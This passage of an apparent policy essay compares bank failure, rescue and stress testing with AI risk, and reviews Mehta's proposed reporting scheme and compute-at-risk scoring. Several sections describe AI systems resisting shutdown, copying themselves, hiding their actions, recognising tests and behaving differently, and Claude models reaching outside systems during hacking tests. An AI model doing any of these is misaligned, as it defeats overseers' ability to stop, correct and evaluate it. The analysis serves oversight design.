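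People can also draw the wrong lesson from small failures. Like Daniel Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky and Soares worry that companies would respond to a failure by building a more intelligent AI, for example after a terrorist tricked a model into helping with a biological weapon. They concede that a near miss might help if the world had already united to solve the problem and was monitoring AI closely.

Learning from small failures can therefore make an irrecoverable failure less likely, but only if its causes appear earlier in a form that people notice and understand.

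### What it costs to forbid trials

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued for years that forbidding a trial because one mistake could be fatal also makes people less safe. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter written four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky (1979) objects to any rule that nobody may try something new without a guarantee against error. He thought the steam engine would never have passed such a test. The first version of a technology is rarely reliable, and later versions improve because people correct its faults.

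Forbidding one risk can also push people towards a greater one. *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, Walter Olson's review of Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* in Reason, gives examples. If a government blocks nuclear power, people burn more coal and wood, and if needless precautions make flying more expensive, more people drive.

Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, which tries to prevent harm in advance, from resilience, the ability to recover from harm that nobody predicted. He thought modern societies spent too much on anticipation, because most of the dangers they guard against never arrive, and the money is then not available for the ones that do. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on the book, repeats his comparison of two earthquakes. The 1971 Los Angeles earthquake killed far fewer people than a slightly weaker one in Managua, Nicaragua, the following year. Wildavsky thought this was because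 a richer society has more resources to spare when something goes wrong.

The survival model leaves out the harm that delay could do. Suppose ten years of preparation would halve the starting q, raising the chance of long-run survival from 78 to 88 per cent. Suppose also that humanity would spend those years exposed to another existential danger that only advanced AI could remove. With these invented numbers, waiting is still safer unless the other danger exceeds about 1.3 per cent a year, which is very high for a threat to humanity's survival. The calculation ignores people who might die during those years of diseases that AI could have helped to cure.

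Wildavsky would probably have questioned whether ten years without trials could halve the danger. In the 1979 letter he wrote, "If experience is unsafe, only theory is left." Yudkowsky and Soares think experience is unsafe here and the theory doesn't exist yet, so they want nobody to build superintelligent AI for now. Wildavsky saw a different drawback in relying on theory, because theorists can imagine an endless number of disasters and no society has the resources to prevent them all.

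But he did not apply his argument to every kind of failure. The letter calls for a balance between anticipation and resilience, and for still guarding against the most likely or most dangerous evils. A year earlier, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had written in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that if the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. The publisher's summary of *Searching for Safety* also says he accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

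Wildavsky's case for trial and error therefore does not cover a failure that removes the ability to correct it, and he seems to have known this. It is still a good argument against treating every AI system as if it could cause such a failure. Banning tests of a weak model would lose useful lessons to avoid a risk close to zero. The hard part is deciding when a model has become powerful enough to cause such a failure, and the developer may not recognise that point when it comes.

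### Relying on resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a newer version of the case for resilience in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces a research organisation called STABL. They take AI's power seriously but doubt that it will transform society quickly. They want a wide range of defences against AI's risks, with alignment as only one of them, and they call resilience the most neglected. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look for protection beyond aligning models and restricting access to them.

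A hospital that can treat patients when its computers are down is resilient in this sense, and so is a power grid that engineers can restart by hand. Such precautions resemble a bank's capital because they help no matter what caused the failure. In the model, they reduce q directly. They help even in the first failure, before anyone has learned from one, and they still help if an alignment fix doesn't work.

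Kapoor and colleagues would also dispute how fast the danger grows. They argue that the pace of change depends more on people and organisations than on what AI can do. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. If harm faces similar bottlenecks, a large gain in capability might raise q only slightly. They also stress that AI lags on open-ended work, as METR's tests suggested. In their own first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote about AI.

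But some bottlenecks protect people only while an AI needs their cooperation. Clinical trials slow down a company that wants to sell a drug, but they would not stop an AI from releasing a virus. Kapoor and colleagues also want to remove some bottlenecks, including the slowness of drug testing, so that people can benefit from AI sooner. A society that followed their advice would have to work out which delays were protecting it.

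Resilience also requires people who are free to use it. *Carrying the Fire* points out that Wildavsky's version assumes a functioning society, with markets and institutions that can pass on the lessons of a failure. Backups and manual controls could stop an AI from taking over, and so might turn an otherwise irrecoverable failure into one that people could correct. They would not help if the AI had already disabled them, or if it controlled the staff or had persuaded them to leave the safeguards unused.

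In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that once a superintelligent AI has turned against humanity, people have essentially lost. The two sides could agree that resilient hospitals and power grids are worth having and still disagree about whether an AI could overcome every defence at once. Banking offers little evidence on that question, because a failing bank can hide its losses and lobby to stay open but can't stop the authorities from closing it once they decide to.

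## Who bears the losses and who can step in afterwards

When regulators close a failing bank, the money it lost is still gone. Countries decide in advance who will bear that loss, and central banks can limit its spread by lending to other banks whose depositors panic. This works because the harm is a shortage of money and because a bank can't refuse to close. AI failures may not meet either condition.

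### The order of losses

On 18 October 2024, a federal regulator closed First National Bank of Lindsay, which had a single office in a small Oklahoma town. American Banker's *Oklahoma bank fails amid claims of 'false and deceptive bank records'* gives its reported assets as $107.8 million and its deposits as $97.5 million, about $7.1 million of which was above the insurance limit. On paper, that left $10.3 million for the owners and any other creditors.

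American law puts depositors ahead of other creditors, and other creditors ahead of shareholders. Other creditors and shareholders usually recover little or nothing, according to the FDIC (2008), which insures deposits and winds up failed banks. The FDIC pays insured depositors promptly, takes over their claim on the bank, and shares the proceeds from the bank's assets with the uninsured depositors. At Lindsay, the FDIC (2024) gave uninsured depositors half their money on the Monday and said they might get more as it sold the assets.

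Halamar (2025), in *Failed Bank Limited Review of First National Bank of Lindsay, Lindsay, Oklahoma*, put the insurance fund's loss at $42.3 million, or 47 per cent of the insured deposits. If the uninsured depositors eventually lose the same share, the losses look like this:

| Who | Had at stake | Loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shareholders and other creditors | $10.3 million | $10.3 million |
| Uninsured depositors | $7.1 million | about $3.3 million |
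| Insurance fund, in place of insured depositors | $90.4 million | $42.3 million |
| Insured depositors | Nothing, once the fund has paid | Nothing |

The losses total about $56 million, more than half of what the bank had said its assets were worth. The owners lost everything, but that covered less than a fifth of the total. Most of the rest fell on other banks, whose premiums finance the insurance fund.

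If premiums are not enough, the FDIC can charge banks more, and after that the government has to pay. This happened in the savings and loan crisis, when the associations' own insurance fund became insolvent and taxpayers covered most of the $160 billion bill.

### Lending, guarantees and resolution

A sound bank can also run out of cash. In the earlier example of a run, a healthy bank lost all its capital by selling loans cheaply to raise 46 for its depositors. If the central bank lends it the 46 and takes the loans as security, the bank doesn't have to sell anything, and it repays the central bank when the depositors come back. Economists call this Bagehot's rule, under which central banks lend in a panic to banks that are solvent but short of cash.

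Mississippi provided an unusually good test of the rule, because the border between two Federal Reserve districts ran through the middle of the state. *Monetary Intervention Mitigated Banking Panics during the Great Depression* (Richardson and Troost, 2009) compares the two halves during a panic in late 1930. The Atlanta Federal Reserve, responsible for the south, rushed cash to banks in trouble. The St. Louis Federal Reserve, responsible for the north, believed that credit should shrink in a recession, so it limited its lending and demanded about $2 of a bank's most liquid assets as security for every $1 it lent. A larger share of banks survived in the southern half, and trade contracted less there.

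Between July 1930 and July 1931, the number of banks fell by 10 per cent in the Atlanta half and 19 per cent in the St. Louis half. But over the four years from July 1929, both halves lost just under a third of their banks. These raw counts include mergers, and the St. Louis Fed began lending more freely in July 1931, so the counts don't refute the study. They do fit the view that emergency lending helps banks survive a run but does much less for banks that have made bad loans.

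A guarantee such as deposit insurance can be cheaper, because it may stop a run before any bank needs to borrow. Resolution is for banks that have actually lost the money. The authority replaces the managers, keeps payments going, sells what it can and shares out the loss.

All of these methods depend on money being replaceable. A depositor doesn't care whether a dollar comes from the bank, the FDIC or the Federal Reserve, and the Federal Reserve can create as many dollars as it needs. Rescue is much harder when a bank owes something the authorities can't create. Most deposits in Lebanon were in US dollars, which its central bank couldn't print, and this is a major reason savers couldn't withdraw their money after 2019. The Federal Reserve had a similar problem in March 1933, because the law required it to hold gold worth 40 per cent of the notes it issued, and in New York the ratio had fallen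 to 24 per cent.

### The rescue of March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which fell in value as interest rates rose. On Wednesday 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold and said it needed new capital. Customers withdrew about $42 billion the next day and tried to withdraw another $100 billion on Friday morning. Together, these amounts were about four-fifths of the $175 billion in deposits that the bank held at the end of 2022.

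California closed the bank that Friday and handed it to the FDIC. About 88 per cent of the deposits were uninsured. A 1991 law requires the FDIC to choose the cheapest way of dealing with a failed bank, and forbids it to protect uninsured depositors if that would add to the insurance fund's losses. The law has one exception, for cases where following the rule would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must recommend the exception in writing. The Treasury secretary then decides, after consulting the president.

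GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025), a review by Congress's auditors, describes how officials went through these steps in about two days. Staff contacted banks to find out who was withdrawing money and how fast. They learned that several other banks with large uninsured deposits were struggling to meet withdrawals, and they expected that businesses cut off from their accounts would miss payrolls. Both boards voted unanimously for the exception. On Sunday, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen approved it for Silicon Valley Bank and for Signature Bank, which New York had closed that day.

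| Decision | Legal power | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closing the two banks | State banking law | The owners and managers lost control |
| Protecting all their deposits | The exception to the cheapest-method rule | Customers could use all their money on Monday |
| Moving the business to temporary banks | The FDIC's powers over failed banks | Accounts and payments kept working until buyers took over |
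| Lending to other banks for up to a year | The Federal Reserve's emergency powers | Banks could repay depositors without selling bonds at a loss |

In *Treasury, Fed, and FDIC Issue Joint Statement* (2023), the agencies announced that the banks' senior managers had gone, that shareholders and some lenders would not be protected, and that taxpayers would bear no losses. By September 2025 the FDIC estimated the cost of protecting the uninsured depositors at $16.7 billion.

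Other banks are paying for the rescue through a special levy (Felton, *Interim Final Rule on Special Assessment Collection*, 2025). The levy applies to each bank's uninsured deposits above $5 billion, measured at the end of 2022. A bank with $105 billion in uninsured deposits paid 0.0336 per cent of $100 billion, or $33.6 million, in each of seven quarters, and slightly less in the eighth. The total is about $265 million. Most small banks pay nothing. The FDIC justified this by saying the levy falls on the banks that benefited most from the rescue (*Final Rule on Special Assessment Pursuant to Systemic Risk Determination*, 2023).

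Taxpayers did not pay for the deposits, but they took on some risk because the Treasury pledged $25 billion to cover possible losses on the emergency loans.

Withdrawals from smaller banks slowed the following week and then stabilised. GAO concludes that protecting the deposits probably helped, but can't separate its effect from the effect of the emergency lending, which officials announced the same day. Several measures of financial stress rose no higher than they had during 2022. That could mean the rescue worked quickly, or that the danger was smaller than officials feared.

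The rescue didn't save every bank. On 16 March, 11 banks deposited $30 billion in First Republic Bank as a show of support (OCC's *Joint Statement by the Department of the Treasury, Federal Reserve, FDIC*, 2023). California still closed it on 1 May. FDIC OIG's *Material Loss Review of First Republic Bank* puts the estimated cost to the insurance fund at $15.6 billion.

### The bank holiday of 1933

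Ninety years earlier, the government had to shut down the whole banking system to get the same result. *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* (Silber, 2009) begins in Michigan, where the governor closed every bank in the state on 14 February 1933 to save one bank in Detroit. People elsewhere took this as proof that their own banks were unsafe. Cash in circulation rose by $1.78 billion, or more than 30 per cent, in four weeks.

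President Roosevelt took office on 4 March and suspended all banking from Monday 6 March. On Thursday, Congress passed an emergency law that let the Federal Reserve issue far more currency. On Sunday evening, Roosevelt said on the radio that only sound banks would reopen, and that money would be safer there than under the mattress. When the first banks opened the next morning, people queued to deposit their cash again. They had returned two-thirds of it by the end of the month.

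Officials could not have properly examined thousands of banks in a week. Silber thinks people trusted the reopened banks because the new law and the Federal Reserve's promise of unlimited currency together amounted to a full guarantee of their deposits. Share prices rose by 15 per cent on the first day of trading. Other economists give more credit to Roosevelt's later decision to let the dollar fall, but that would not explain why people returned their cash to the banks in March.

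In 2023 the authorities closed two banks. Silicon Valley Bank's customers got all their money after one weekend, and every other bank opened as usual on Monday. Through trial and error, regulators had acquired tools that Roosevelt's officials lacked or had to improvise, including an insurance fund, a procedure for taking over a failed bank and a central bank not limited by its gold reserves.

### The price of rescue

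Critics usually object that what the authorities did in 2023 adds to moral hazard, because banks and their depositors may expect to be rescued again.

The effect of expected rescues on bank risk-taking is difficult to measure because governments tend to rescue banks that are already in trouble. To get around this, Dam and Koetter (2012), in *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, used regional politics in Germany, which affected the chance of a rescue but had no direct effect on how risky a bank was. They estimated that a large increase in a bank's expectation of rescue (two standard deviations) raised its probability of serious trouble from 6.6 to 9.4 per cent. *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking* looked at German savings banks that lost their government guarantees. Investors began charging these banks more to borrow, and the study found signs of substantial moral hazard under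 the old guarantees. German banks that had never had the guarantee showed no such changes.

The extra risk may also appear in banks that nobody has promised to rescue. *Competition, Risk-Shifting, and Public Bail-out Policies*, which covers banks in many rich countries, found that guarantees strongly increased risk-taking by the protected banks' competitors, but found no evidence that they increased it at the protected banks. A likely reason is that a protected bank can borrow cheaply and undercut its rivals, which then look for profit in riskier loans.

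Defenders of rescue reply that refusing it in the middle of a panic costs more. Suppose a crisis costs 30 per cent of a year's output without a rescue and 10 per cent with one. Rescue is then worthwhile unless expecting it makes crises more than three times as frequent. The German estimate is an increase of about 40 per cent, well short of a tripling, but it is for individual banks and so can't settle the question.

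Governments also find it hard to keep a promise not to rescue anyone. The United States let Lehman Brothers go bankrupt on 15 September 2008, lent $85 billion to the insurer AIG the next day, and guaranteed money market funds by the end of the week. If a rescue is likely anyway, it makes sense to ensure owners and managers still lose, as they did in 2023.

Accepting the moral hazard that comes with rescues makes sense only if a rescue is possible. If nothing could reduce the damage from a certain kind of failure, the only useful policy would be to make that failure less likely.

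### Which AI harms money can repair

Many AI failures resemble bank losses. If an AI gives away free meals or deletes a company's files, the developer can pay for the damage. Other harms are harder to compensate for with money.

| Harm | What money can do |
| --- | --- |
| Lost sales, wrong payments, repairs to a hacked system | Replace nearly all of the loss |
| Leaked private information | Pay for some of the consequences, but not make the information private again |
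| Injury or death | Pay for care and support the family |
| A pandemic that kills millions | Pay for treatment and recovery, if the economy still works |
| Permanent loss of human control over AI | Nothing |

Even where money would help, the developer may not have enough. A developer worth $500 billion that caused $5 trillion of damage could pay for at most a tenth of it. It would therefore have a version of the bank's moral hazard even if nobody had promised to rescue it.

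A bank's losses fall first on its shareholders, who chose to invest in it and hoped to profit. By contrast, the three organisations whose systems Claude models entered from April 2026 onwards had no stake in the tests that went wrong.

Liability law is meant to move such losses back to whoever caused them. In the United States, claims over harm from AI have so far relied mainly on ordinary state law about negligence and defective products. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue the chatbot company Character.AI over her teenage son's death, and treated the app as a product for some of her claims. The company agreed to settle in January 2026. The settlement left open how far a developer is responsible for harm that results from someone else's use of its general-purpose model.

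The European Commission decided in February 2025 to withdraw a proposed law on AI liability. A revised directive on defective products will still allow some claims, because it counts AI and other software as products. It covers anything put on the market after 9 December 2026. If a developer refuses to hand over evidence, a court can presume that the product was defective. But only individuals can claim, so a company hacked by an AI agent would need to use other laws. In most EU countries, a developer can also avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the fault at the time. That defence might often succeed with AI, since developers frequently don't understand why a model misbehaves.

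Insurance against AI losses is developing slowly. Some insurers at Lloyd's of London have sold cover since 2025 for losses from AI tools that perform badly. But the standard wording that many American insurers use for business liability policies has included optional exclusions for generative AI since January 2026.

Insurers have reason to worry that many AI losses could occur at once. Suppose that 1,000 companies each have a 1 per cent chance per year of losing $10 million. If their failures are independent, the insurer can expect about 10 claims a year, or $100 million, and the chance of more than 20 claims in a year is below 1 in 500. If the companies all use the same model and the same fault hits them all, the average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer has a 1 per cent chance each year of owing $10 billion. Mendonca and Baily cite an estimate that three companies have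 about 88 per cent of the market for language models sold to businesses, so one fault could realistically affect many insured companies.

Banks have the same problem, which is why deposit insurance needs a government behind it. A government could also back AI insurance, and that would probably work for financial losses. But a deposit guarantee can also prevent a bank run, because depositors run when they fear losing their money. A promise to compensate victims doesn't itself prevent an AI failure, although a developer that expects to pay may be more careful.

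### What people can still undo

Sometimes people can stop the harm at its source, which is better than paying for the damage. This is easiest when the model runs only on computers its developer controls. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and began restoring the previous version three days later. Restoring an old version stops the damage from growing, but it does not undo the harm already done, just as closing a bank does not recover its bad loans.

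Customers can make it harder to withdraw a model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users complained so much that the company brought it back for paying subscribers within days. The stakes were low then. If hospitals and payment systems came to depend on one model, a government might hesitate to withdraw it even after a serious failure, just as it hesitates to let a large bank close. The FDIC deals with this problem by setting up temporary banks that keep accounts working. An earlier model could serve as a similar stopgap if it were capable enough and didn't have the same fault.

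Governments can also force a developer to act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict it, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it, and to fine a provider that refuses. This should work against a company that does a lot of business in Europe, although the model might stay available elsewhere. The Commission would still have to find out about the problem first.

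These powers are much weaker once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers a computer needs to run it. In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. But anyone in Italy could still download the company's published R1 model and run it at home. A regulator can order a developer to stop distributing a model, but can't find and delete every copy. A bank regulator's task is much easier, because deposits are entries in a ledger that the authorities can take control of.

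A pathogen is worse still, because it copies itself. In 1977 a strain of flu appeared that was nearly identical to one from the 1950s, probably because of a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. Its descendants infected people for about thirty years. If somebody used an AI to design a pathogen and then released the pathogen, a government could not stop the outbreak by correcting or withdrawing the AI, though vaccines and quarantine might limit it.

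Whether an AI failure can be reversed depends partly on choices people make before it happens. If a hosted model turns out to have a dangerous ability, its developer can still fix the problem, but the same ability may be permanent in a model whose weights have been published.

### When the failing system can resist

Somebody has to be able to carry out a decision to step in. With a bank, this is almost automatic, because a bank can act only through people and nearly all of them will obey the law. Once the FDIC takes charge, the managers have no legal authority, the staff take instructions from the FDIC, and other banks deal with the FDIC instead of the managers.

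Banks and their owners do resist in other ways. Lindsay's records seem to have concealed its condition, and in December 2025 the trust that succeeded Silicon Valley Bank's parent company was still in court with the FDIC over a $1.71 billion deposit claim. These tactics can delay a closure or change who pays, but they don't let a bank keep operating once it has been closed.

A government can stop an AI only if it can make the company act and the company can control the AI. Banking is good evidence about the first condition, since an AI company also depends on staff, courts and bank accounts. It provides almost no evidence about the second, because a bank has no equivalent of an AI with aims of its own.

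At present, developers can normally step in after an AI failure. After the incidents of 2026, Anthropic could still stop its models and change how it ran its tests. The earlier blackmail tests showed that a model can behave as if it wants to keep running, but they did not show that it could stop a determined developer from switching it off.

A more capable system might succeed in avoiding shutdown, for example by copying itself to computers that the company doesn't control or persuading people to keep it running. The government could then order the company to shut it down, but the company might be unable to comply, even if it desperately wanted to. Fining the company would achieve nothing, because it would already be doing its best, and compensation would not stop the harm.

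An AI's resistance to being stopped would matter even if it only caused a delay. Officials needed a weekend to decide what to do about Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, and they could take that long because the closed bank could do nothing in the meantime. A resisting AI could use those two days to make itself harder to stop.

An AI system could also hide what it was doing, as Yudkowsky warned, so that nobody realised they needed to act. Bank managers hide losses too, but a run or an unpaid debt eventually exposes the losses.

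People disagree about how likely it is that an AI system will resist being shut down, and the history of banking can't settle that. It does show how much the FDIC's skill at closing banks depends on practice. More than 500 American banks have failed since the start of 2008, and when the FDIC handled a failure badly, it cost more money and the agency learned from it before the next one. Developers can practise shutting down AI systems that don't resist, but they can't safely practise on one that does unless it is too weak to succeed.

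## Which financial safeguards could be used for AI

Regulators can limit the damage from a failed bank by closing it in an orderly way. To find and guard against weakness earlier, they use stress tests, capital buffers that grow during booms, and supervisors who follow a single bank all year. They also make large banks plan for their own closure. Most of these tools rely on measuring something about a bank, so their use for AI depends largely on whether anyone can measure the equivalent in an AI system or the company that runs it.

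### Stress tests

In its annual stress test, the Federal Reserve invents a severe recession and estimates what each large bank would lose in it. The scenario specifies figures such as unemployment of 10 per cent and a steep fall in house prices, and statistical models turn these into losses on each type of loan. Suppose the scenario would cost a bank 4 per cent of its assets, and the minimum capital is 4.5 per cent. The bank then has to hold about 8.5 per cent, so that it would still meet the minimum after the losses. (The real calculation weights assets by risk and allows for dividends.)

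The most famous stress test took place in spring 2009, during the financial crisis. It covered the 19 largest American banks and found that ten of them needed a combined $75 billion in additional capital. Nathan Barnard, who has studied stress tests as a model for AI regulation, thinks the results did a lot to restore confidence. Bank share prices moved unusually when the Federal Reserve announced the results, which suggests that investors learned something new from them.

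Barnard also says it is hard to prove that stress tests prevent crises, because crises are rare. The closest thing to a trial was in 2020, when American unemployment briefly passed 14 per cent, higher than in that year's stress-test scenario. The large banks survived, but governments were giving households and businesses enormous support, so the banks' survival is weak evidence that the tests work.

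The 2009 test also had a government backstop that an AI test would lack. The Treasury had promised capital to any tested bank that couldn't raise it privately, so officials could announce a bad result without starting a run. If a test found that a widely used AI model was dangerous, no government could supply the alignment it lacked.

Barnard concludes that the people who test AI should be independent of politicians, as central banks mostly are, and should keep the details of the tests secret so that companies can't prepare for them. He found that central banks did not compete to offer the easiest test, although banks move business to wherever the rules are lighter. In an interview on Aaron's podcast, he warned against overstating the analogy and accepted that regulation modelled on central banks might fail if AI began improving itself rapidly.

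### Tests that left out the scenario that mattered

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that Congress created to support the mortgage market, comfortably passed their regulator's stress test before 2008. They then needed $191 billion of public money. In the test's worst scenario, house prices fell by 13 per cent, but they actually fell by 18 per cent.

The difference matters because mortgage losses don't rise in proportion to the fall in house prices. Suppose a borrower owes 85 on a house worth 100. If the price falls by 13 per cent, the borrower can still sell for 87 and repay the loan. If it falls by 18 per cent, the sale raises only 82, leaving a loss of 3. The regulator had also kept using a model based on old data, partly because the law required it to tell the two companies about any changes. Barnard is fairly forgiving about the choice of scenario, since a regulator that prepares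 for every imaginable disaster makes banks hold a lot of capital for disasters that never happen.

Silicon Valley Bank is a clearer example of a missing scenario. Rising interest rates ruined it, but the Federal Reserve's main scenarios for 2022 and 2023 had short-term rates close to zero. The bank was not due to take its first stress test until 2024, and it might well have passed if it had taken one earlier.

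AI testers face a harder version of this problem because they have no long record of past disasters, though they do have access to some models. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the US government signed agreements in May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Testers can put a model in a difficult situation and count how often it misbehaves, but they can't convert that count into an expected loss, and a model that recognises the test may behave differently outside it.

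The government has not followed Barnard's recommendation on secrecy either. In August, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the government would share its framework for vetting models with participating companies but not with the public. Companies could therefore prepare for the tests, while outside experts could not point out what was missing. The Federal Reserve now asks for public comments on its stress-test scenarios and models every year. This also helps banks prepare, but it lets everyone else look for gaps.

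Testing a company's precautions is easier than testing a model's character. An examiner could plant a fake sabotage attempt in the company's logs and time how long the staff take to notice it, or order a model's shutdown and count the copies still running an hour later. These results would be useful even if nobody understood the model's motives.

### Buffers that grow in booms

Basel III allows regulators to raise capital requirements during a credit boom and lower them in a slump, which is the opposite of procyclical regulation. Their starting point is the credit gap, which is the ratio of lending to GDP minus its long-term trend. When the gap is between 2 and 10 percentage points, the suggested extra capital is:

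extra capital (% of risk-weighted assets) = 2.5 × (gap − 2) / 8

If lending is 150 per cent of GDP and the trend is 144 per cent, the gap is 6 points and the formula gives 1.25 per cent. The formula gives zero when the gap is below 2 points and stays at 2.5 per cent when it is above 10.

The formula can fail badly in a recession. If GDP falls by 5 per cent and lending doesn't change, the ratio rises from 150 to about 158, which under the formula means more capital just when banks need relief. Regulators therefore treat it as a guide. The Bank of England cut its buffer from 1 per cent to zero in March 2020, which freed banks to keep lending, though the effect is hard to separate from that of other government support. The Federal Reserve gained the power to impose such a buffer in 2016 but had not used it by 2025. If regulators have to switch on a safeguard during a boom, they must make an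 unpopular decision when they have the least evidence of danger.

### Mehta's reporting system

Mehta adapts this buffer and five other parts of Basel III to models that companies use internally. The proposal begins with a reporting system. Company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators would report four kinds of finding:

- dangerous abilities, for example in hacking or biology
- signs of autonomy, such as a model copying itself or avoiding oversight
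- security breaches, including theft of a model
- alignment faults, such as hidden backdoors

A government coordinator would rank the reports by severity and send each one to a specialist group with a response plan agreed in advance. It would also look for patterns that no single company can see, such as the same jailbreak working on two companies' models. Mehta suggests that in the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, could receive the reports, while the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, could deal with the technical side. Neither can currently compel companies to report, so the scheme would start as a voluntary pilot.

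This part of the proposal depends on little that banking has and AI lacks. It addresses the failure in the Rajan episode, where people knew about a danger and nobody had to act. However, a reporting system can't pass on what nobody has noticed, and slow detection was the main weakness in the incidents of 2026. Mehta also worries about the coordinator, since a government could use the reports to spy on companies' progress or punish those it dislikes. The proposal therefore includes legal limits on the data and an expiry date, so the scheme would end unless legislators renewed it.

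### Mehta's three measures

The second part of the proposal sets safety requirements using three numbers. Effective compute-at-risk estimates how much harm a misaligned model could do:

compute at risk = C × A × R

C is the amount of computing used to train the model, adjusted for efficiency. A is the model's autonomy, and R is its reach, meaning how many users and other systems it can affect. A and R are scored from 0 to 1, with 1 assigned to the most autonomous or most widely deployed model in the industry.

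Mehta works through an invented example, Model X, which about 400 researchers use inside a large AI company. It took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. It has many tools but can't deploy code by itself, so A is 0.70. It also writes to a system that feeds into the company's products, so R is 0.15 even though no customer uses it directly. This gives:

3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10^25

Because the company has revealed only some of the model's permissions, the scorers are unsure about A and R. They use the top of each range, 0.85 and 0.25, which doubles the result to 6.4 × 10^25. The strictest tier begins at 5 × 10^25, so Model X falls into it only because the company didn't reveal the rest of the permissions.

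The next measure counts hours of safety testing, weighted by the testers' independence and access to the model.

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The last measure, the alignment robustness score, rates how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure, from 0 to 1. Model X refuses harmful requests reliably in short tests but does worse on long tasks in unfamiliar conditions.

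| Measure | Model X | Illustrative threshold | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute at risk | 6.4 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | Strictest tier |
| Weighted testing hours | 588 | At least 1,000 | Too little testing |
| Alignment robustness | 0.62 | At least 0.75 | Too fragile |

The company would have to restrict the model's network access, suspend its link to the products until an audit, stop adding users or tools, and pay for an independent evaluation. Mehta stresses that all the thresholds are illustrative.

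The weights give the company a good reason to use outside testers. To make up the 412 weighted hours it lacks, it would need 412 hours from fully independent testers with full access, or about 1,370 from its own staff. But a large company could easily supply the 1,370 hours, and so pass without any more outside scrutiny. Requiring a minimum number of independent hours would prevent this.

### A capable model in isolation

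Multiplying the three factors can understate the danger when one of them is close to zero. If a company keeps its most autonomous model in a sealed test environment, with C at 3 × 10^26, A at 1 and R at 0, the compute at risk is zero, however dangerous the model would be if it got out.

Mehta anticipates this and prevents a score of zero by adding a small minimum value of R for highly capable models, without specifying its size. A minimum of 0.05 would give this model a score of 1.5 × 10^25, well below the strictest tier. Reaching that tier would take a minimum of at least one-sixth, which is higher than the 0.15 that Mehta's example gives a model connected to real products. A separate rule in the proposal would also help by tightening controls as soon as a model crosses a declared danger threshold in testing.

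R also depends on whether the isolation is real. Anyone scoring the 2026 hacking tests on Claude would have set R close to zero, because the testers believed the models had no internet access.

Because autonomy is measured against the industry's leader, a model's score can fall even if the model hasn't changed. If another company built a model twice as autonomous as the current leader, Model X's autonomy would drop from 0.70 to 0.35 and its central estimate would halve. This also affects Mehta's version of the buffer that grows in booms. The proposed Capability Surge Index mainly tracks how fast compute at risk is rising across the leading companies. If every model became twice as autonomous at the same time, their autonomy scores would stay the same and that part of the index would not reflect the increase. Mehta also includes benchmark trends and danger thresholds in the index, which might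 reflect it, but a fixed scale for autonomy would be simpler.

AI companies would also have reasons to choose flattering values, as German banks did with their risk models. The newest Basel rules limit how much a bank can gain this way. If a bank's own model puts its risk-weighted assets at 60 and the standard formula gives 100, the bank must use at least 72.5. For AI, Mehta proposes standard scoring tables, publication of both the company's score and the standard one, and outside audits.

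### Whether an alignment score can do the work of capital

A bank's capital covers losses whether they come from bad mortgages or from fraud. An alignment score provides no similar buffer, because a model that scores 0.75 has no reserve of good behaviour to draw on when something unexpected happens.

In Mehta's scheme, restrictions on the model provide the protection, and the scores are used only to set how strict those restrictions should be. This is closer to how banks weight their assets by risk, and it is a more reasonable use of an uncertain number. But a bank regulator can compare capital with possible losses because both are in dollars. Network isolation and compute at risk have no common unit, so a similar comparison can't establish how much isolation is enough for a compute at risk of 6.4 × 10^25.

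The robustness score also rewards consistency, so a model that recognised every test and behaved perfectly in it would score close to 1 even if it behaved badly elsewhere. Companies would be tempted to train their models on the scored tests, and Anthropic's experience with honeypots shows that such training can improve scores much more than behaviour. A low score would still be a useful warning, since it reflects a fault that testers have seen, but a high score is much weaker evidence and would not justify relaxing other protections.

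Mehta concedes that the measures are estimates built on other estimates and could give false assurance, and proposes using them first in a pilot that could prove them wrong. The planned exercises include a simulated theft of a model and a simulated attack on the training process, and officials would time the response. The exercises may be more valuable than the scores.

### Supervisors inside the company

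Large banks also have supervisors who watch them all year. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight most important American banks. Supervisors read the bank's reports, some of them daily, meet managers and can demand almost any document. They mostly judge how well the bank manages its risks. They can also ask why a manager felt comfortable with a decision, which they couldn't learn from a standard form.

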